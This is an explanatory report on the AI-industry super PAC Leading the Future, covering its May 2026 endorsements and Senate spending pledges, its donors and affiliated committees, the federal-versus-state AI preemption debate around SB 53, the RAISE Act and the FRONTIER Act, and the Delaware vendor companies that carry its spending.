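# Leading the Future's Senate Spending and House Endorsements in May 2026

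## What Leading the Future is and what it announced in May 2026

Leading the Future is a US political committee that spends money to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry to Congress. Most of its money comes from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In May 2026, about six months before the midterm elections, it endorsed three Democrats and ten more Republicans in House races, promised to keep spending on a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky, and pledged $2 million to help Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. One of the Democrats, Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, distanced herself from the group when a reporter asked about the endorsement, then reversed herself. The group made these moves to get a single federal law on AI in place of the separate laws that states have been passing.

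### Super PACs, independent expenditures and endorsements

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of political action committee. An ordinary PAC may give a limited amount of money to a candidate's campaign. According to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*, the limit for the 2025–2026 elections is $5,000 per election for a committee that has more than 50 contributors and has given to at least five federal candidates, and $3,500 for other committees. A super PAC may not give a candidate cash, goods, services or coordinated advertising, but it may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs, and spend without limit independently of candidates' campaigns.

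Super PACs date from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that companies and unions could spend as much as they liked on elections. The ruling did not address super PACs. Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that they arose from action by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal committees report what they raise and spend, and from another case, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. In that case, a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures. By the 2023–2024 election cycle there were 2,526 super PACs, and USAFacts puts their combined receipts at $5.1 billion and their independent expenditures at $2.7 billion.

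The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* sets out two tests for an independent expenditure. The message must expressly call for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, and it must not be coordinated with a candidate, campaign or party. An advertisement that praises AI in general, or asks viewers to support a federal AI law, fails the first test. An advertisement that a super PAC runs at a candidate's request or suggestion fails the second, and the law treats it as a contribution to the campaign, which a super PAC may not make. The campaign that benefits from an independent expenditure does not have to report it, so anyone tallying the outside money in a race has to look at the spenders' filings rather than the candidate's.

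An endorsement is only a public statement of support. It doesn't commit the group to spending, and the candidate need not have asked for it. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked* reports that, according to Hoyle's spokesperson, Hoyle learned of her endorsement when the group published it. A pledge is a sum that the group announces it will spend. It isn't legally binding either, and it appears in no filing. The public can check only reported spending, meaning the independent expenditures that a committee has disclosed to the FEC by a given date.

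### Why winning a primary can settle who goes to Congress

American parties choose their candidates in primary elections, held on different dates in different states, and the winners compete in the general election in November. In most House districts, one party is almost certain to win in November. David Wasserman of the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, told Lopez (2026), in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive*, that his organisation rated just 18 of the 435 House races as toss-ups. Including races that leaned towards one party, the total was 36, down from 48 at the same point in Donald Trump's first term. Wasserman attributed most of the decline to new district maps in Texas and California. Texas redrew its map at Trump's request to create five more seats that could favour Republicans, and California responded with five more for Democrats.

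By the end of May, NPR's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) counted more than 90 percent of House seats as relatively safe for one party. Forecasters rate a seat as safe when it is almost certain to stay with the party that holds it, so whoever wins that party's primary can expect to win in November too. The same is true of a Senate race in a state that votes heavily for one party.

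Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections. The Unite America Institute calculated that 7 percent of voters decided 87 percent of House races in 2024. The institute campaigns for open primaries and has a reason to pick a stark figure, but the low turnout is not in dispute. In a primary, an outside group has fewer people to reach with advertisements, letters and text messages. The candidates also belong to the same party and may differ very little except on an issue such as AI.

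Primary rules vary by state, and some of the differences matter for the May announcements. Lopez counted 17 states that close their primaries wholly or partly to voters from outside the party. Louisiana joined them in 2026. It had long put all Senate candidates on one ballot open to every registered voter, but its legislature changed the rules so that only Republicans, and unaffiliated voters who choose a Republican ballot, may vote in the Republican primary. If no candidate wins a majority there, the top two advance to a runoff. California and Washington still use a single ballot for everyone, and the top two candidates advance to November regardless of party, so a candidate who finishes well ahead in June or August may still face a competitive race in the general election.

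### The group, its leaders and its aims

The group launched in August 2025 with Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as its main backers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that the new network had $100 million to support friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The other early supporters were Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity, and the angel investor Ron Conway. The group planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

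Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. In a joint statement at the launch, they said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and build "a patchwork of regulation", and they presented their group as a way to counter it.

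Leading the Future is the network's lead committee. It passes money to two super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which is for races involving Democrats. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors. By mid-April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the lead committee took in during the first quarter.

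The group says it wants a "national framework", its name for one federal AI law that would replace differing state rules. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* describes the group's main goal as electing people from both parties who will support such a law. The group also spends against candidates. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who favours tighter rules on the industry. The group pledged millions to keep Bores out of Congress.

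By the start of May 2026 the group was already well known and disputed in the primaries. It had supported candidates in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois in March. In April it announced another round of spending, reported by Fox News, that included an open House seat in Georgia. It had also endorsed five House Democrats: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. On April 15 a coalition of 14 advocacy organisations wrote to Democratic members, naming those five, and asked them to disavow the endorsement. In the letter, which appears in The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), the coalition objected to the group's connections with the Trump administration and its support for overriding state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products.

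### Fairshake and Public First

Leading the Future's founders modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's successful super PAC network. Fairshake spent close to $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. Fairshake helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her bid for a California Senate seat. Vlasto was also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake. Citation Needed, a tracker of political spending by technology companies, describes Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, including its separate committees for each party.

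Public First, the rival network founded in response to Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Two former House members lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists three super PACs under a nonprofit parent, Public First Action. Stewart's committee, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans and registered with the FEC on November 25, 2025, according to Citation Needed. Carson's committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supports Democrats.

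Much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and said the group opposes any override of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. That position puts it directly at odds with Leading the Future, though both want a federal AI law. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections. Anthropic's employees have given directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Citation Needed cites critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more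 than $80 million by June 30, a quarter of it in the preceding ten days.

### The announcements of May 2026

- May 8: Leading the Future endorsed three more Democratic members of the House ahead of their primaries. They were Val Hoyle (Oregon's 4th district), Rob Menendez (New Jersey's 8th) and Ritchie Torres (New York's 15th). All three had said that AI needs regulation, Axios noted, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Vlasto spoke of building "a broad coalition of policymakers" at federal and state level.

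- About May 13: Transformer published Hoyle's responses to the endorsement. In the first, Hoyle said that AI must not harm workers or people in general, and her spokesperson stressed that she had not sought the group's support. After the reporter asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a new statement in favour of a broad federal framework and then revised it several times. The last version explained the endorsement as part of the group's effort to widen its coalition.

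- May 19: Kentucky, Oregon and Georgia held primaries. The network had supported candidates in each state: Representative Andy Barr for the Senate in Kentucky, Hoyle in Oregon, and the Republicans Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston for House seats in Georgia.

- May 22: The group endorsed ten more House Republicans. It also planned to keep spending for Barr until November, as part of a $750,000 investment that had begun during the primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*.

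- Between May 20 and May 26: The group pledged $2 million for the Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma and a further $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington. Fox News (2026) reported both sums first. The report already counted Georgia among the primaries behind the group, which rules out a date before May 20, and Miller (2026), in *Leading the Future*, described the Senate pledge on May 26.

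The group said it would spend $1.5 million of the $2 million immediately. Trump backed all three Senate candidates. Representative Julia Letlow faced a runoff in Louisiana on June 27 against John Fleming, the state treasurer. Kurt Alme, a former US attorney, was running in Montana's primary on June 2, and Representative Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's on June 16. The group promised to reach voters through broadcast, cable and streaming ads, direct mail and text messages so that its candidates would be "defined early".

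The House money was for two Republicans in states where all candidates appear on a single primary ballot. Jay Obernolte, whom the group called a proven champion on AI, was running for reelection in California's 23rd district, which had its primary on June 2. Angela McKinney was running for an open seat in Washington's 4th district, which had its primary on August 4. Their $750,000 was separate from the $750,000 for Barr in Kentucky. The sums named in the May announcements total $3.5 million, or 2.5 percent of the $140 million that, according to Axios, Leading the Future and Build American AI planned to spend on the midterms.

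## The federal AI law the group wants

Leading the Future wants a single federal AI law that would override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Without preemption, a federal law would only add another set of rules to those that states already have. The effect of preemption on AI companies would depend on which state laws it overrode and what federal duties replaced them, and the group has said little about either.

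### How a federal law overrides a state one

The state laws that matter most to the largest AI developers are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both deal with catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety plan that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish staff who warn of serious dangers.

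The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it has the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and also requires a published safety plan, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties before signing it, which brought it closer to SB 53, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

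The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a federal statute doesn't cancel every state law on its subject. If the statute doesn't mention state laws, a court will usually set one aside only if companies can't obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act might well survive that test. A company could, for example, meet both a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident to California and a 72-hour deadline for reporting it to a federal agency. To be sure of displacing the two laws, Congress would have to write an express preemption clause.

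Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, is an example. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people and businesses that use or deploy AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. The word "new" leaves some doubt about statutes already in force, but the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets. If a state tried to enforce one of them, a developer could invoke the clause in court, and a judge would decide whether it covered the state law.

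The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules because it puts federal duties on the same kind of company. The federal column below draws on the summary and the bill's text, both of which Trahan's office published.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
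| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, with continuing outside assessment of the very largest developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million per violation per day for breaking the publication, reporting and audit rules; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

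A moratorium, by contrast, stops states from making or enforcing AI laws for some years, without necessarily replacing them. Its legal basis is also weaker. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order state legislatures not to legislate, and that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties or give them rights. Congress could also choose a federal floor, which sets minimum duties nationwide and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A floor would not give Leading the Future the uniformity it wants.

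### What Leading the Future has asked for

The group had not endorsed a specific bill when Transformer reported on it in May 2026. Vlasto described the law the group wanted by its goals: jobs for American workers, winning the race against China, and safety for children, users and communities. Supporters of a strict law and supporters of a very loose one could both agree with these goals.

The closest thing to a text of the law the group wants is the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, which the group's nonprofit has said it supports. The framework is a list of nonbinding recommendations to Congress (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome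 national standard", according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*.

The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development at all because it considered development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reported. It also wanted to bar states from penalising a developer when someone else used its model to break the law, according to Fox News. States would keep their general fraud laws, consumer and child protection laws, zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools.

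A law on these lines would free frontier developers from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it is less clear what it would require of them instead. The framework's priorities include child safety, free speech and preparing workers for AI, and Crossan and colleagues also note its warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. If Congress took "minimally burdensome" as its test, it would have little reason to copy the state duties into federal law, let alone add to them.

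The group's position on state laws had become less clear by July. In May, according to Transformer, it said it opposed only state regulation and wanted some federal safeguards. In July Vlasto denied to CNBC that the group was against state laws and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act, which was less strict than the version pushed by Alex Bores, the group's best-known target. The two statements are consistent if the group will accept state laws that match California's until Congress acts, but the RAISE Act is among the laws a federal framework would most likely override. Vlasto still asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and named no bill, although a bipartisan House draft had been public for a month. It is unclear whether the group has endorsed a bill since.

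### The attempts in Congress

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly since 2025 to override state AI laws, but none of their attempts has become law. In the first, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republicans' budget package. A budget package can pass the Senate with a simple majority but has to stick to fiscal matters, so Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money. Opponents told The Texas Tribune (2025) that this would force states to choose between protecting consumers and extending broadband to rural areas. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the ban's firmest critics.

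In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blamed its failure on vague drafting and the convoluted design needed to satisfy the budget rules. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz also voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail.

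Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorization bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard". Leading the Future planned to spend $10 million on a three-week campaign for preemption, according to Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*. Val Hoyle, whom the group would endorse six months later, opposed preemption. Senate Majority Leader John Thune conceded to Fox News that the idea was controversial and said any version had to preserve states' rights. In early December Scalise gave up, acknowledging that the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. The preemption language never came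 to a separate vote.

Later that month, Trump turned to an executive order. It told White House officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, and their recommendations became the March framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. An executive order can pressure states but can't repeal their statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported in late November that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

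The next attempt was a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whom Leading the Future had just pledged to help, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how models are used and deployed, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said California would lose AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's preemption as narrower than the 2025 moratorium,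 which would have covered nearly every kind of state AI law.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23. Their four co-sponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Subramanyam, who like Obernolte had Leading the Future's support, called the bill "not perfect" but a step in the right direction. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary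 of an updated version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported.

In the Senate, Thune and Cruz have been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a September Reuters report. At that time, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and Semafor described the draft as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

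That chance was almost gone by early December. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers and decide what comes to the floor. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard. Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything Republicans did on AI. Many Democrats will want much more federal regulation in exchange for overriding those laws.

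### The arguments for and against a single rule

The best argument for a single federal rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a different version for each state. The state with the strictest rule therefore sets the terms for everyone, including people who had no vote on it. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* makes this case about California and New York. Supporters add that companies have to pay lawyers to track fifty sets of duties, some of which may clash. The industry argues that the resulting delays would help China, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

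SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak evidence for the claim about costs. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they barely affect startups, and a large developer can satisfy both by writing one safety plan and meeting the shorter deadline. The argument is stronger for laws such as AB 2013, which has no revenue threshold, and as a prediction about future laws. Illinois has already gone beyond the other two states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and another state could add a requirement that conflicts with the rest.

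Opponents reply that a patchwork of state laws is better than nothing, and that only states have put binding safety duties on frontier developers. If Congress removes state laws and then fails to agree on federal ones, those developers would be left unregulated. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". The Tech Oversight Project and its allies warned in their April letter that preemption would also ban state laws that protect workers and state laws against predatory surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set what each customer pays.

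That warning applies much better to the 2025 moratorium than to the FRONTIER Act, which would leave in place state laws on the use of AI and the protection of minors. The bill is also tougher than the state laws in several respects. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. State attorneys general who opted in could sue developers for violating the federal rules, although their cases would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

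A weak federal law would still be a problem if states couldn't strengthen it, because no one could then require more than the federal minimum. The FRONTIER Act gives some support to this worry. It would let a new Commerce Department official raise the size thresholds by regulation, which would release some developers from federal duties, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. States might then be unable to impose those duties themselves. The three-year limit in the June draft would have forced Congress to revisit the question, but the summary of the July bill doesn't mention an expiry date.

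Public First has fought efforts to override state laws, but Brad Carson, one of its leaders, told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar view in its commentary on the June draft, which it called the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. It advised Congress to pass the draft only after changing it to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

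## How the money travels from donors to advertisements

To get such a law through Congress, Leading the Future has to use its donors' money to win votes for particular candidates. Most of the money goes from a donor to Leading the Future, then to American Mission or Think Big, and then to a Delaware-registered company that the super PAC lists as its advertising supplier. The committees have to report each of these payments to the FEC, although some reports come months later. The filings don't trace the money beyond the Delaware companies, so they don't show who makes the ads, buys the airtime or sends the text messages.

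### The donors

Four people have provided almost all of the money. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company on August 22 and attributes half of it to each founder. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave a second $12.5 million on February 11, 2026, according to Citation Needed, bringing their totals to $25 million each. Perplexity gave $100,000. Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, an affiliate, and a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 directly to American Mission, another affiliate.

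A super PAC has to name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, with dates and amounts. It must also make a genuine attempt to find out each donor's address, occupation and employer, but it doesn't have to succeed. Leading the Future's report has no address for either of the Brockmans and no occupation for Anna. Names can also come out late. The group disclosed the Brockmans' September gifts on January 30, four and a half months after receiving them. In 2026 it filed quarterly, so the February gifts became public only on April 15, as Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported. By then Texas, North Carolina and Illinois had held their primaries.

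The Brockmans had promised $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but the couple never gave it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the Times's reporting, quotes a June message to OpenAI staff in which Greg Brockman wrote that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for employees. Neither the Brockmans nor Leading the Future would comment to the Times.

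The filings support this account. Leading the Future had $51.1 million at the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Over the next three months it transferred $20 million to its affiliates and finished June with $31.5 million, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. It would have finished with far more if it had received another $25 million. In December 2026, Citation Needed's tracker still listed no gifts from the couple other than those from September 2025.

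### Raised, committed and spent

Published totals for the network vary widely, and matching totals can rest on different evidence. NOTUS reported the group's claim in January that it had raised $125 million. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) and Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) both give about $125 million based on FEC records.

| Total | Source | What it measures |
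|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Leading the Future, January 2026 | Money for the super PACs and the nonprofit, probably including promised money that had not arrived |
| $125 million | Campaign Legal Center, May 2026; Koltai, November 2026 | Donations in FEC records, with Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million counted twice |
| $80.8 million | Citation Needed, December 2026 | Money the super PACs reported raising, apparently with one $5 million transfer counted twice |
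| $75.9 million | Sum of the donors that Citation Needed lists | Money that outside donors gave to the super PACs |
| $37.6 million | Citation Needed, December 2026 | The network's 243 independent expenditures |

The group's January figure covered the second half of 2025. For the same period, the super PACs reported raising $50.8 million and having $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The group claimed $70 million in cash across the whole operation, which would mean that its nonprofit had about $20 million. More than $50 million of the $125 million is still unexplained. Most likely, the group had already counted the second contributions of $25 million each from the Brockmans and from Andreessen and Horowitz, which would bring the total to about $121 million.

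This breakdown is an inference, but the group's next announcement fits it. By mid-April the group claimed more than $140 million, roughly $15 million more than before, although it had received $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in the meantime. It had therefore probably counted at least part of their gift in January. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the network, also questioned at the time whether the money was new or part of an earlier commitment.

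The $125 million in the complaint is an error because Campaign Legal Center counted the same $50 million twice, once from the venture capital firm and once from its two founders. Leading the Future's report marks the founders' entries as a "partnership attribution", meaning that they show each founder's share of the firm's money. The report's $50.1 million total for contributions is correct only if the firm's $25 million and the founders' $25 million are the same money. Wieder seems to make the same mistake in linking $100 million to the firm in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'*.

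Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million is much closer to the $75.9 million from the listed donors. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but NOTUS reported that $5 million of Think Big's 2025 receipts came from Leading the Future, so that money is counted twice. Subtracting it leaves $75.8 million.

The $37.6 million covers only independent expenditures, so it leaves out office costs, most polling and consulting, state elections and anything the nonprofit spent. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Subtracting that balance and the independent expenditures from the donors' $75.9 million leaves about $18 million for everything else.

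### A super PAC for each party

Leading the Future pays for election advertising through its affiliates rather than buying it directly. Transformer's tracker showed no independent expenditures by Leading the Future itself as of June 4, and Citation Needed's December tally lists all of the network's spending under its affiliates. Leading the Future sent $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big on December 15, 2025, another $5 million each on February 24, and $10 million each between April and June. Adding these transfers to the affiliates' later spending counts the same money twice.

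A super PAC can legally support both parties, but its ads must name the committee that paid for them. Having two committees lets the network make opposite appeals to Democrats and Republicans under different names. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that a Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA". American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". A voter who saw one of these ads would have had no reason to connect it with the other. Public First uses the same method, and its Republican and Democratic super PACs ran ads in Texas that suited each party's view of Trump.

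The two affiliates' mission statements, which Campaign Legal Center attached to its complaint, are almost identical apart from the party. Both promise to support candidates with "a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those without one. Both affiliates also share personnel with Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, is Think Big's treasurer, and American Mission has the same treasurer as Leading the Future.

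By December, Think Big had made $18.7 million in independent expenditures and American Mission $16.3 million. The network spent half of its total supporting Republicans and 28 percent supporting Democrats. It spent the remaining 22 percent, $8.2 million, opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, and reported no spending against Republicans.

Two smaller committees have narrower purposes. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. American Mission Florida is a state committee that has supported Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor. The committee received $3 million from Leading the Future in the first quarter, Axios reported. Its spending on the governor's race isn't part of the $37.6 million, which covers only federal elections.

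### The nonprofit

Build American AI can keep its donors secret and run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticise the candidate's record on AI, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". NOTUS explains that a nonprofit running such ads may have to file only an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service showing how much it raised. But it must tell the FEC what it spends on broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election.

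In return for this secrecy, the nonprofit can't make election campaigning its main activity under tax law, whereas a super PAC can do nothing else. Build American AI has instead tried to influence public opinion of the industry, partly by paying social media influencers. WIRED obtained sample messages that the group gave them, and Tech Oversight (2026) reproduced one. The message warned that China could take American jobs and get personal data "from me and my kids", and ended by declaring support for "Team USA". WIRED noted that influencers don't always disclose who is paying them.

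It is unclear who funds the nonprofit. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, but the lead committee can't have given it more than about $1 million by the end of that year. The committee's report shows total disbursements of $11 million, of which $10 million went to other committees. If the nonprofit had the $20 million in cash that the group's January claim implies, most of it must have come directly from donors whose names are not public.

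Money in the Public First network passes first through a nonprofit, Public First Action. Koltai found that it had given $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican one. The super PACs have to name Public First Action as the donor, but not the people or companies that gave to it. Since Anthropic's own gifts can't go towards elections, the source of much of this money is unknown. Leading the Future is more transparent about the sources of its election spending, since most of that money comes from named donors to a super PAC.

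### The Delaware companies

The public learns quickly when American Mission or Think Big pays for an ad. A super PAC must report independent expenditures within 48 hours of spending $10,000 on a race. In the last weeks before an election, it must report them within 24 hours of spending $1,000. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on July 25, lists $48,951.63 for text messages about Harriet Hageman, a Republican candidate in Wyoming, and $7,500 for media production. American Mission's treasurer certified, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was not coordinated with a candidate. The only supplier listed is Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, whose address is a mail centre in Reno, Nevada.

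Think Big pays a similar company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. In its complaint, signed on May 5, Campaign Legal Center calculated that Lantern had received 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending and that Summit Ridge had received 94.4 percent of American Mission's. It found no website for either company and no clients outside the network.

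The sums grew as the primaries went on. The Intercept found in October that the network had sent more than $30 million through the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, gives $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern. Each figure is higher than the corresponding super PAC's independent expenditures because the companies also received money for services such as polling, research and consulting.

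Campaign Legal Center argues that the super PACs are breaking the law by not naming the firms that did the work. A committee must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. It usually doesn't have to list a supplier's own contractors. The FEC set out this exception in 1983, in advice to Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It relied on the fact that the campaign's media firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

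The complaint is strongest on the last of these points. A search of federal records found no other committee paying either company and identified only one other client for Summit Ridge, American Mission Florida. The evidence that the companies aren't really independent is circumstantial. They have the same registration date, similar addresses and an implausibly wide range of services for new businesses. The complaint doesn't identify who owns or works for them.

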